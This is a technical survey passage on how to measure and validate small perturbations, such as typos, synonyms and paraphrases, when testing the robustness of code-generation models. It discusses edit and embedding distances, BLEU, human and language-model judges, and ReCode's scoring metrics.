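A one-character typo can change the model's input more than replacing a whole word, because a misspelt word usually breaks into different tokens. In an example from *From Tokens to Words* (2024), "development" is a single token, but the misspelling "develfopment" splits into "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". Typos of this kind turned single-token words into two to five tokens. Replacing one common word with another often changes only one token, even if it reverses the meaning.

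The number of tokens a typo changes depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer trained on ordinary web pages is more likely to have a single token for the common typo "teh" than one trained on carefully edited text. ByT5, which splits text into bytes, gives every unaccented English letter its own token, so one mistyped letter changes exactly one token.

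To isolate this effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers. The models with two unusual tokenizers, ByT5 and TokenMonster, were substantially more robust to changes in the text than those with standard ones. All the models had about one billion parameters and were tested on multiple-choice questions, so the size of the advantage may differ in large code generators.

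Limiting the number of changed tokens would match the model's input more closely, but models split text into tokens differently, so the same limit would allow different changes for each model. Characters and words are better units for comparing models, though the same edit distance may not affect every model equally.

### Distances between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Its training places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*, and the embedding distance is 1 minus this cosine:

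$$
\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},\qquad d_{\text{emb}}=1-\cos(u,v).
$$

Embedding similarity is appealing because a faithful rewording can be close to the original however many letters it changes. Cao (2025) found in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that this similarity rises with human ratings on average. But small words that reverse a sentence's meaning often barely change its embedding.

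Cao compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. One model's similarity scores were 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase, so requiring a score of at least 0.85 would reject the harmless paraphrase and accept the negation.

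The negated sentence also came out closer than the paraphrase in almost 23% of the sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent. A reversal of meaning can be hard to detect in a long sentence too. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) includes a 44-word sentence about research grants in which changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a similarity of 0.96, while a negation gave 0.98.

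Embedding similarity is also an unreliable measure of changes to numbers. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on phrases such as "5 meters" and found that similarity depended heavily on how the numbers looked. Two widely used models rated "2.5 metres" as more similar to "7.5 metres" than to "3 metres". In a test of which of two measurements was closer to a third, the best model was right 75% of the time and the average was 68%, where guessing would give 50%.

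One model also gave "nine liters" low similarity scores with every amount written in digits, and even "9 liters" scored fairly low. An embedding budget may therefore count the harmless change from "4" to "four" as larger than the change from "4" to "5".

The scale of similarity scores varies from model to model. In Cao's experiments, the E5 models gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs of texts that people considered almost unrelated, while most other models gave such pairs scores between 0.2 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.85 is therefore much stricter with some models than with others.

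The embedding distance is not a metric, because it can violate the triangle inequality. If three vectors point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each 45-degree step has a distance of 0.29, but the distance from the first vector to the last is 1. The straight-line distance between vectors obeys the triangle inequality, but it isn't strictly a metric on texts either, because an embedding model might give two different texts the same vector.

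### Steps that match no text

A language model represents each token as a vector, and a white-box attacker can shift these vectors by any amount, as with pixel values. The shifted vector rarely corresponds to anything a person could type, because it typically no longer belongs to any word in the vocabulary (*Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, 2019).

*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) had earlier restricted shifts in a word's embedding to the directions of existing words, so that people could read each shift as a replacement. For example, the embedding of "least" might shift towards that of "most", but a small shift would still end between the two.

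Measuring changes by distance between word vectors can make a model look either less or more robust than it is. A model may fail on a shifted vector that no description can produce, and that failure is weak evidence about real inputs. If the nearest other word lies 0.5 away and the budget is 0.1, no reworded text falls within the budget, so a model would get a perfect score on real descriptions without being tested on any changed ones.

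### Learned scores and overlap scores

Some measures compare the texts in more detail than a single pair of vectors allows. BERT-score gives every token a vector that depends on the words around it, then matches each token with the most similar one in the other text. If the original has vectors *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>m</sub> and the changed version *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>n</sub>, then

$$
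R=\frac1m\sum_{i}\max_j \cos(u_i,v_j),\qquad P=\frac1n\sum_{j}\max_i \cos(u_i,v_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.
$$

*R* drops when something in the original has no good match in the changed version, and *P* drops when the changed version adds something new. Because *F* averages over tokens, one decisive word in a long description has little effect on the score.

Other scores come from a model that takes both texts together as input and rates their similarity. Paul and colleagues use one of these, a version of the language model RoBERTa trained on human ratings of sentence pairs. With suitable training data, such a model can learn that "least" and "most" are opposites.

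Neither kind of score is a metric in the mathematical sense. BERT-score uses cosines, which do not guarantee the triangle inequality, and a model that takes both texts as input may give a different score when their order is swapped. Scores can also exceed 1. In Paul and colleagues' results, average RoBERTa scores range from 1.04 to 1.26, so a limit of 0.85 chosen for a scale of 0 to 1 would make no sense.

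Overlap scores count the sequences of words that two texts share. For BLEU, *p*<sub>n</sub> is the share of *n*-word sequences in the changed description that also occur in the original, *c* is the number of words in the changed version and *r* the number in the original:

$$
\text{BLEU}=\min\!\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}.
$$

When 4 becomes 5 in the example, 9 of 10 single words remain, as do 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 4 of 7 sequences of four. The product of these shares is 1/4, and its fourth root, the BLEU score, is 0.71. The three typos and the faithful rewording each leave no sequence of four words unchanged, so both versions score 0. BLEU thus rates the two harmless versions as completely different from the original and the two versions that change the task as fairly close to it. Some versions of BLEU use smoothing to avoid zero scores,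 but the typos still alter far more sequences than one replaced word does.

BLEU isn't symmetric, so 1 − BLEU is not a metric in the mathematical sense. Deleting "long" from the end of the example gives a BLEU score of 0.895 when the shorter text counts as the changed version and 0.880 when the longer one does. ChrF compares short runs of characters, so a typo lowers ChrF less than it lowers BLEU.

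### Combined budgets

An attack can make a small change by one measure and a large one by another. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues tested several attacks on a news classifier and reported both edit distance and embedding similarity. BAE-R and CWBA changed 15.1 and 15.7 characters on average, but the similarities were 0.97 and 0.65. Researchers therefore often impose several limits at once.

Liguori, Improta and colleagues (2022), in *Can NMT Understand Me?*, did this for a model that translates English descriptions into assembly code, the basic instructions of a processor. They replaced words with near neighbours from a table of word vectors, under three limits:

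- **Number of words.** They replaced 10% of the words in each description, and at least one.
- **Similarity.** The BERT-score between the old word and the new one had to be above 0.85.
- **Part of speech.** A verb could replace only a verb, a noun only a noun, and so on.

Their example shows why one limit is not enough. In "clear the contents of the register", the verb "empty" is a good replacement for "clear". "Purify" is a synonym in everyday English but makes no sense for a register. "Shift" is a programming term, but it means a different operation.

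Liguori and colleagues changed all 305 test descriptions at random within these limits and checked the resulting code by hand. The number of correct programs fell from 70 to 56, a statistically significant drop of a fifth, yet the researchers conclude that the model can cope with synonyms. Scores based on textual resemblance changed much less, with exact matches to the reference code falling from 19.7% to 18.1%.

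Deleting all the verbs also left 45 correct programs, and deleting words such as "register" and "label" left 64. These deletions followed none of the three limits and could remove information the task needs, so the results don't show that the model is more sensitive to missing verbs than to synonyms at an equal distance.

Changes can also exceed the 10% limit, because at least one word must be replaced and many of the descriptions are short. "Push the contents of eax onto the stack" has eight words, so replacing one changes 12.5% of it. In a four-word description, replacing one word changes 25%.

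On the MBPP example, the combined budget has the same weakness as the single measures. Replacing "least" with "most", or 4 with 5, changes one word in ten and keeps the part of speech, so only the similarity limit or the list of near neighbours could rule out either change. Liguori and colleagues took their candidates from word vectors adjusted to reflect relations between words, which may keep "most" off the list for "least". The three typos and the faithful rewording, however, both exceed 10%.

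In practice, many changes that stayed within similarity limits have still altered the meaning. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues cite a word-replacement attack whose developers found that 56.5% of its changes altered the meaning.

Combining limits also makes budgets harder to compare. If one study allows changing 10% of words with a similarity of at least 0.85, and another allows 20% with at least 0.95, each budget permits some changes that the other forbids. Two metrics *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> with limits δ<sub>1</sub> and δ<sub>2</sub> combine into a single metric, max(*d*<sub>1</sub>/δ<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub>/δ<sub>2</sub>), with a limit of 1. This doesn't work for cosine similarity or BERT-score, since neither comes from a metric.

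### What makes a budget reproducible

A budget such as "δ = 5%" leaves most of the decisions open. To repeat a test, another researcher needs to know:

- **The unit and the operations.** Without a stated unit, as with the AlgoLisp distances, four edits may mean characters, words or tokens. Some versions of edit distance also count a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit.
- **The text that counts.** For the 51-character description alone, 5% allows two edits. If the length includes a function signature and worked examples, and the whole prompt has 400 characters, it allows 20.
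- **The denominator and the rounding.** A ratio may use the original length, the longer length or the whole editing sequence. A rule such as "at least one word" can override the percentage, as it did in the assembly test.
- **The exact scoring model.** A similarity limit needs the name and version of the model, the scale of its scores and the direction of comparison if the score is not symmetric.
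- **The scope of each limit.** A similarity of 0.85 between two words is a different condition from 0.85 between two whole descriptions, where one replaced word may hardly register.
- **The starting point.** If an attack makes several changes in a row, each distance may run from the original or from the previous version. Ten steps that each stay within δ of the last can end far outside the budget.

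Paul and colleagues found that the choice of measure can affect which models a test can distinguish. The most useful addition is therefore the complete set of original and changed descriptions, with the distance between each pair. Other researchers can then recompute the results under a different measure and see whether the changes used the full budget or stayed well within it.

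## Checking that the changed description still asks for the same program

A limit on the distance between the original and changed descriptions can still allow an edit that changes the task. If 4 becomes 5 in "find all words which are at least 4 characters long", a model that follows the new description fails the old tests and is recorded as broken, while a model that overlooks the change passes.

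The size of this error depends on how many changes alter the task. Suppose a share *v* of the changed descriptions keep the original task. The model fails the old tests on a share *f* of these and on a share *g* of the others. Then

$$\text{measured failure rate}=v f+(1-v)\,g.$$

For a perfect model, *f* is 0 and *g* is close to 1, so the measured rate is about 1 − *v*. *SPARK* (2026) uses language models to reword programming tasks, and 92.0% of the new versions both kept the original meaning and showed the intended kind of change. If all the others had altered the task, a perfect model would appear to fail on about 8% of the new versions.

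Searching for harmful changes makes the error much larger, because the search tries many candidates and keeps one that makes the model fail. If 2% of candidates alter the task and the search tries 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one alters the task is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 87%. The attack would then appear to break even a perfect model on most tasks. Real candidates are not independent, but the validity rate of random changes is still a poor estimate of the rate among changes that a search selects.

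### Models that ignore changes that matter

A model can also be too stable, giving the same answer after a small change to the input has altered the correct one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such a change an invariance adversarial example, and distinguish it from a sensitivity adversarial example, a small change that alters the model's answer. Ordinary robustness tests cover only sensitivity examples, on the assumption that no change within the size limit affects the correct answer.

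The MBPP example shows what happens when this assumption fails. Let *x* be the description with 4 and *x*′ the one with 5, so that *d*(*x*, *x*′) = 1 in character edits. As before, *S*(*x*) is the set of correct programs for *x*. No program is correct for both descriptions, because they require different outputs for a text that contains "four". Now suppose that a model *M* is perfectly robust at *x* with a budget of one edit, so its program passes as a solution to *x* for every description *z* within that budget:

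$$M(z)\in S(x)\ \text{ whenever } d(x,z)\le 1.$$

Setting *z* = *x*′ gives

$$M(x')\in S(x)\ \text{ and }\ S(x)\cap S(x')=\varnothing,\ \text{ so }\ M(x')\notin S(x').$$

The model must therefore get *x*′ wrong. The nine versions with the digits 1 to 9 are all within one edit of each other, so a model can be perfectly robust on at most one of them, and only by writing a wrong program for the other eight.

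Tramèr and colleagues showed the effect on images of handwritten digits. A mathematical proof guaranteed that one network would keep its correct label on 87% of the test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. The researchers changed 100 images within this limit, trying to turn each digit into another. The network still gave 96% of them the original label, but it agreed with human viewers on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of another 50 images that a researcher altered by hand. The proof was correct, but changes within its limit could turn one digit into another.

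Defences made the problem worse. Among automatically altered images that people saw as a new digit, an ordinary network matched the human label 51% of the time, while a robust one called Binary-ABS matched it only 8% of the time. This evidence comes only from images, but the AlgoLisp models that kept writing `(strlen a)` after the string's name changed to *b* made the same kind of mistake without any robustness training.

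Researchers have to check the changes themselves, because a better distance measure would not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always places inputs with the same answer closer together than inputs with different answers is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, a classifier could copy the label of the nearest known example, and a programmer could solve a task by copying the program of the nearest solved description.

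### Protected words

The simplest precaution is to forbid edits to the parts of a description that determine the program, such as variable names, numbers and comparisons. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, leave equations unchanged when they add typos to benchmark questions. Their language-model judge still found a few altered meanings, which came from damage to words such as "greater than" or from deleting "of" or "to" between two quantities. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) instructs a language model to keep all numbers, entities and constraints when it rewords a text.

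A rewrite can drop a requirement even when individual words are protected. In *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o improve the descriptions in HumanEval. It changed "Return a space-separated string of numbers from 0 to n, including n" to "Constructs a space-separated list of numbers from 0 to n". The new description keeps 0 and *n* but drops "including n" and changes the string to a list. They ran 12,834 variants, including rewrites like this one, against the original tests, and they don't describe checking whether the variants kept the original meaning.

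In this case the rest of the prompt still makes the original task clear. The function signature specifies a string, and the worked example returns "0" when *n* is 0, whereas a program that left out *n* would return an empty string. A validity check should therefore cover the whole prompt, because an edit that is harmless with an example beneath it can change the task if there is no example.

Protection also narrows the test. Real users misspell variable names, and an experiment that never touches those names cannot show how a model copes.

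### Stricter similarity thresholds

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of the success of published attacks depends on loose limits on the changes allowed. It studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a text classifier makes a mistake. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, and this was counted as a successful attack.

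People rated whether changes made by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree").

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its limits. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between an old word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required at least 0.98 between whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. They attacked BERT, a language model they had trained further for each classification task.

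| Texts | Meaning preserved, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

Some of the lost successes may have been valid, since tighter limits also exclude some faithful rewordings. Still, the drop shows how much the result depends on the settings. When the researchers removed only the limit on word similarity, the success rate rose again to between 53% and 87%.

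Loose limits had also distorted the comparison between the two attacks. TextFooler had the higher reported success rate, but under the same strict limits GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often on one-sentence reviews (12.0% against 10.6%). *Elephant in the Room* (2020) likewise found that most attacks fooled their target classifiers but did not properly preserve the original label.

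These thresholds cannot be reused unchanged for task descriptions. A negative film review usually stays negative after a slight shift in meaning, but a similar shift in a task description can make a correct program wrong. If an embedding model rates a negation as closer to the original than a faithful paraphrase, no threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the negation.

### Comparing the loss in the input with the loss in the output

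Another approach accepts that a change may cost some meaning and asks whether the output lost more. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, developed it for machine translation. Let *x* be the original sentence, *x̂* the changed one and *y* a reference translation. The model translates *x* as *y*<sub>M</sub> and *x̂* as *ŷ*<sub>M</sub>. With a similarity score *s* between 0 and 1, the relative loss in the output is

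$$d_{\text{tgt}}=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{s(y,y_M)-s(y,\hat y_M)}{s(y,y_M)}\right),$$

and the success of the attack is

$$\mathcal S=s(x,\hat x)+d_{\text{tgt}}.$$

A value above 1 means that the translation lost a larger share of its meaning than the input did. The similarity measure is chrF, which correlated better than BLEU with human ratings of changed French sentences (0.59 versus 0.42).

In one experiment on French-to-English translation, an attack that could substitute any word had an input similarity of 0.743 and an output loss of 0.256, which add up to a score of 0.999. An attack that swapped letters inside words caused a slightly smaller loss, 0.236, but kept a higher similarity, 0.866, for a score of 1.102. Only the letter swaps therefore counted as successful on average.

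The formula works less well for programs that either pass or fail. If a correct program becomes incorrect, *d*<sub>tgt</sub> is 1, and the total exceeds 1 if the two descriptions have anything in common. Changing 4 to 5 in the description would therefore count as a successful attack. Michel and colleagues note that tasks with right or wrong answers need a different threshold, but the criterion then only requires a minimum similarity between the two descriptions.

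Their scale for human raters is easier to reuse. It runs from 0 to 5, where 2 means some key information differs and 4 means the meaning is essentially the same but some expressions are unnatural. On this scale, changing the number 4 in the task description to 5 should score 2, and adding a few harmless typos should score 4.

### Human raters and language-model judges

The wording of the question affects what raters report. Morris and colleagues asked raters directly about meaning because people may call two texts "similar" when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a 14% drop in naturalness reported by ReCode's raters, but a drop in naturalness does not show that any task changed. For code, a more precise question is whether some input requires different outputs under the two descriptions. A rater who can name such an input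 has shown that the task changed.

Romanou and colleagues checked whether each changed question kept the same expected answer and still contained the information needed to reach it. Three experts labelled 35 examples for each combination of benchmark and perturbation, and agreed in 89% of cases. GPT-5 then checked 2,400 examples and flagged five (0.2%).

GPT-5's judgments matched the experts' 94% of the time, which fits poorly with the estimate that only 0.2% of questions were altered. If the examples that both judged were typical, most of the 6% disagreement must be changes that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted, and the true share of altered questions could be closer to 6% than to 0.2%. The check covered six benchmarks, apparently the multiple-choice ones, where the answer options can help a reader make sense of a damaged question. HumanEval, which Romanou and colleagues also perturbed,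 has no answer options.

A language-model judge must therefore be tested too. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests judges on both variants that should reverse their decision and variants that should not. For task descriptions, a researcher could mix harmless typos with edits known to change the task, such as replacing a 4 with a 5, and count how many of those edits the judge detects. The task-changing edits are needed because a judge that accepts every description would score very well on typos alone.

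When new paraphrases are easy to generate, wrongly rejecting some equivalent ones does little harm. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* keeps only the paraphrases that a strict judge marks as equivalent. But if the judge mostly rejects the paraphrases that change the wording most, the remaining test will be too easy.

### Running programs against new tests

Running the code gives firmer evidence than a rating. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) uses tests to check edits to programs. It keeps an edit meant to preserve behaviour only if the edited program passes every test, and an edit meant to change behaviour only if the edited program fails at least one.

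A description cannot run, and rerunning the original solution against the original tests proves nothing, because neither has changed. Someone who has not seen the original description has to write new tests and a new solution from the changed version. Two runs then compare the tasks:

1. **The original solution on the new tests.** A failure suggests that the original program is no longer correct.
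2. **The new solution on the original tests.** A failure suggests that the changed description permits programs that the original rules out.

The first run catches the change from 4 to 5 only if the new tests include a word of exactly four characters. The second run is needed when a change removes a requirement, such as "in sorted order", because the original solution still passes the new tests.

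A failure may also come from a mistake in the new tests or the new solution, so a person should inspect the failure. Using the attacked model to write both is risky because it may misread the description the same way each time.

### Descriptions with no single correct program

Some changed descriptions do not determine a program. A contradictory description has no correct program, so *S*(*x*′) is empty. An incomplete description leaves out a requirement, so *S*(*x*′) contains programs that do not meet the original description. An ambiguous description has several readings, each with its own set of correct programs.

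*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a description as ambiguous only if two plausible readings give different outputs for some input. "Remove duplicate occurrences" is ambiguous by this definition. For the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, it can mean removing every number that repeats, which leaves 1, 3, 5, or keeping one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

Incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory descriptions cause large drops in measured performance. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 introduce these flaws into HumanEval and MBPP descriptions. Five reviewers found the intended flaw in 93% of the changed descriptions, and the researchers revised the rest. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-32B solved 86.0% of the original tasks, 61.1% of the incomplete ones, 56.1% of the ambiguous ones and 8.5% of the contradictory ones.

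Larbi and colleagues used the original tests throughout, so these figures don't measure robustness. When a description is contradictory, a model passes only if it happens to ignore the part that conflicts with the original task. The experiment does show that models write code when they should point out the problem. The models were also poor at telling clear descriptions from unclear ones, with a best score of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

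Yang and colleagues used a measure that depends less on which reading of the description the tests were written for. They generated five programs from each description and counted how often two of them gave different test results. For GPT-4 on HumanEval tasks, this conflict rate rose from 14% with the original descriptions to 28% with the ambiguous ones. GPT-4's pass@1 on BigCodeBench, another collection of tasks, fell by about 30 points for all four kinds of ambiguity, while no other model's fell by more than about 10. A drop this uniform may have a cause other than ambiguity.

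Hand-checked labels can still be wrong. One of Yang and colleagues' variants asks for "the product of the digits", while the original task asks for the product of only the odd digits. They treat both as plausible readings, but a reader of the variant could hardly guess the restriction. The variant sets a different task, with the answer 180 for 3526 instead of 15, so code that solves it fails the original tests.

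The models in those two experiments date from January 2025 or earlier. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 419 programming problems from which annotators had deleted information. The models could ask questions before writing code, but they seldom did. GPT-5 asked an average of 0.70 questions per task, while the annotators considered 1.65 necessary. Its pass@1 was 41.1%, compared with 52.5% on the complete descriptions. When the researchers supplied the missing answers, the models scored only slightly lower than on the complete descriptions. A clarifying question is often the best response to such a task, but a test that only runs code would count it as a failure.

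One of Fang and colleagues' examples has the opposite labelling problem. The task starts with a stack of 100 cards and allows at most 100 operations, each adding or removing one card. The annotators deleted the sentence stating that the stack always has a card to remove. That already follows from the two numbers, so the task is unchanged. The model's program nevertheless started with an empty stack and crashed, so this is a genuine robustness failure.

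### Accepting, relabelling or discarding a change

The decision depends on which programs are correct for the whole changed prompt, including its signature and examples.

| Finding | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The same programs are correct | "wprds" for "words", or a deleted sentence that follows from the rest | Accept, with the original tests |
| A different program is correct | 5 for 4, or "the digits" for "the odd digits" | Relabel: write new tests and report the result separately |
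| More programs are correct, and the wording is still clear | "in sorted order" deleted | Relabel, with tests that accept every permitted output |
| Several plausible readings | "remove duplicate occurrences" | Discard from the robustness score, or use to test whether the model asks |
| Contradictory requirements | a list that must be both ascending and descending | Discard from the robustness score, or use to test whether the model objects |
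| Unreadable text | a key word that no reader can reconstruct | Discard |
| Judges cannot agree | one rater sees a second reading and another does not | Discard, and report how many such cases there were |

If a search stops at an invalid change, it may miss a valid change within the budget that breaks the program. Discarding the invalid change and recording the task as robust could therefore make the model look better than it is, so the search has to continue until it finds a valid failure or runs out of attempts.

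## Testing with a fixed list of natural changes

The most common way to test a code generator is to choose changes from a list prepared in advance. A script picks a type of change, such as keyboard typos, and applies it at random places in each description. The model writes a program from the changed text, and the program is then run against the original tests. The changes don't depend on the model's answers, so every model can be tested on the same changed descriptions. Paul and colleagues observe that earlier studies used different changes but all reported overall figures, such as the share of attacks that succeed.

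The changes on these lists are meant to be natural, meaning that people might really make them. When Wang and colleagues built ReCode, the best-known test of this type, they left out attacks that use feedback from the model. Such attacks often take more computation, and it is hard to keep their changes natural.

### Changes to characters, words and sentences

Most catalogues sort changes by whether they alter characters, words or sentences. A character change imitates a typo. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026), swapping two neighbouring letters turns "function" into "fucntion", and replacing one letter turns "number" into "numver". A word change replaces, adds or deletes a word, and a sentence change rewrites the whole request. In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) replace "find" with "locate" as a word change, and turn "Print even numbers from a list of numbers"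 into "Given a list of numbers, print the even numbers" as a sentence change. Liu and colleagues sort nine changes into the same three groups.

Many studies replace words with synonyms, but this label can cover different changes because, as Paul and colleagues point out, the studies choose synonyms in different ways. ReCode and NLPerturbator take them from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) replaces a token with one of the ten tokens whose embeddings are most similar, which may include words with the opposite meaning.

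The groups also differ in how much text they change. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) measured the size of its changes on three benchmarks. On all three, character changes were the smallest, word changes were larger, and paragraph changes were the largest. On MBPP, the paraphrases expanded one short sentence so much that the number of character edits exceeded the length of the original. If a model fails more often on paraphrases than on typos, the cause may be the amount of change rather than the kind.

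Some lists mix noise with changes that can alter the task. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tests ten models on vague wording, missing details and syntactic noise. A missing detail can change which programs are correct.

### ReCode's ten changes

Wang and colleagues presented ReCode in 2022 as the first robustness benchmark for code generation. It contains more than 30 changes to docstrings, function names, code and layout. The ten that alter docstrings come from NL-Augmenter, a library of text changes, with settings chosen to keep the results natural. For example, a letter has a 5% chance of being mistyped, and a word has a 35% chance of being replaced with a synonym.

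Without limits, the library could damage code inside a description. For example, it might change "Create a list a[][]" to "Create a list [a][]". ReCode therefore extracts the names of functions, variables and types from the prompt and the reference solution, and protects them from change. Ordinary words can still change, even when they matter to the task. In one of the published examples, "string" becomes "chain".

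Seven of the ten changes are random, and ReCode makes five versions of each. The other three (translation into German and back, and the two changes of tense) always give the same result, so ReCode applies each one once. Each docstring therefore has 38 changed versions.

### Robust pass, robust drop and robust relative

Wang and colleagues score the results with three formulas. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>s</sub> be the *s* changed versions of a description *x*. The model writes *n* programs from each version, and *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>) is program number *i* from version *j*. Let *r*<sub>x</sub> be the number of values of *i* for which *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>), …, *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>s</sub>) all pass the tests. Robust pass is the pass@k formula with this stricter count in place of the number of correct programs. Over *N* tasks, it is

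$$\text{RP}_s@k=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{\binom{n-r_x}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Robust drop expresses the loss as a share of the original score:

$$\text{RD}_s@k=\frac{\text{pass@}k-\text{RP}_s@k}{\text{pass@}k}.$$

Robust relative counts changes in both directions. With one program per description, it is

$$\text{RR}_s@1=\frac{RC_s^{[-]}+RC_s^{[+]}}{N},$$

where *RC*<sub>s</sub><sup>[−]</sup> counts the tasks that the model solves from the original but fails on at least one changed version. *RC*<sub>s</sub><sup>[+]</sup> counts those that it fails on the original but solves on at least one changed version.

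The main experiments used greedy decoding (temperature 0), so the model wrote one program per description. Robust pass is therefore the share of tasks that the model solves on every version of the description. For the overall docstring score, a task counts only if the model solves it under all ten types of change, including all five versions of each random type.

The best of the nine models was CodeGen-16B-mono, an open model with 16 billion parameters. On HumanEval, it solved 50 of 164 tasks (0.305) from the original docstrings and 21 (0.128) on all 38 versions, a robust drop of 58%. On MBPP, its score fell from 0.407 to 0.163, a drop of 60%.

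The next table gives this model's robust drop for each type of change. The examples come from a longer version of the MBPP description about words of at least 4 characters.

| Change | Example | Drop on HumanEval | Drop on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | "fUnctiOn" | 42% | 35% |
| Added or missing spaces | "w hichare" | 42% | 29% |
| Mistyped letters | "leasy" | 38% | 31% |
| Synonyms replacing words | "chain" for "string" | 34% | 43% |
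| Swapped neighbouring letters | "chraacters" | 32% | 25% |
| Synonyms added after words | "find discover" | 26% | 29% |
| Translation into German and back | "all words in a string at least 4 characters long" | 20% | 5% |
| Changed word endings | "to found all word" | 12% | 2% |
| Past tense | "which was at least" | 0% | 1% |
| Future tense | "which will be at least" | −2% | 2% |

The negative figure means that the model solved 51 tasks in the future tense and 50 in the original. The bottom two rows and the translation row use one version of each task, while the other rows use five and so give the model five chances to fail. Part of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from the scoring.

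Typos could mislead a model even when an example made the task clear. One HumanEval task asks for the decimal part of a number and includes an example in which 3.5 gives 0.5. CodeGen-16B-mono correctly wrote `number - int(number)`. When the description contained typos such as "decimposev" and "pert" for "part", but the example was unchanged, it wrote `int(number) + (number - int(number))`, which returns the original number.

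Embedding similarity did not predict which changes would hurt performance. Docstrings with random capitals had an average similarity of 1.00 to the originals, presumably because the embedding model ignores capital letters, but the change caused one of the two largest drops on HumanEval. Translation into German and back lowered the average similarity to 0.91 but caused half as many additional failures.

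### What the three scores reward

CodeGen-16B-mono's robust relative score on HumanEval was 35.4%, or 58 tasks. If the 21 tasks that survived every change were all among the 50 it had solved originally, then 29 tasks went from success to failure on at least one version, and the other 29 went from failure to success. A user who rewords a failed request can benefit from these gains, but robust pass counts only the losses.

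On HumanEval docstrings, a different model also came first on each of the three scores. CodeGen-16B-mono had the highest robust pass, keeping 21 tasks. CodeGen-2B-mono, a much smaller model from the same family, had the smallest robust drop, 47%, going from 38 tasks to 20. GPT-J, a general language model, had the best robust relative score, 11%, although it kept only about six tasks. A model that solved no tasks at all would get 0%, the best possible robust relative score. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three scores.

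The measured drop also grows with *s*, because more random versions give more chances to find a failure. Wang and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and saw the drop begin to level off. They chose 5 because the computation required grows in proportion to *s*. A robust pass score from five versions is therefore not comparable with one from ten, and the same bias affects every worst-of-several score. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) still uses the metric, applying it to a newer system that translates programs from C to Rust.

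### The human ratings

Five programmers rated samples of ReCode's changes for meaning and naturalness. To rate meaning, they compared 150 original prompts with their changed versions and gave each pair 0 if the meaning changed completely, 0.5 if it changed slightly and 1 if it stayed the same. The average was 0.92 on both HumanEval and MBPP, and for 90% of the pairs, most raters chose 1. The original prompts scored 0.92 for naturalness on both benchmarks. The changed ones scored lower, 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP, mainly because of typos, random capitals and swapped letters. The raters agreed moderately about meaning (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement) and less about naturalness (0.36).

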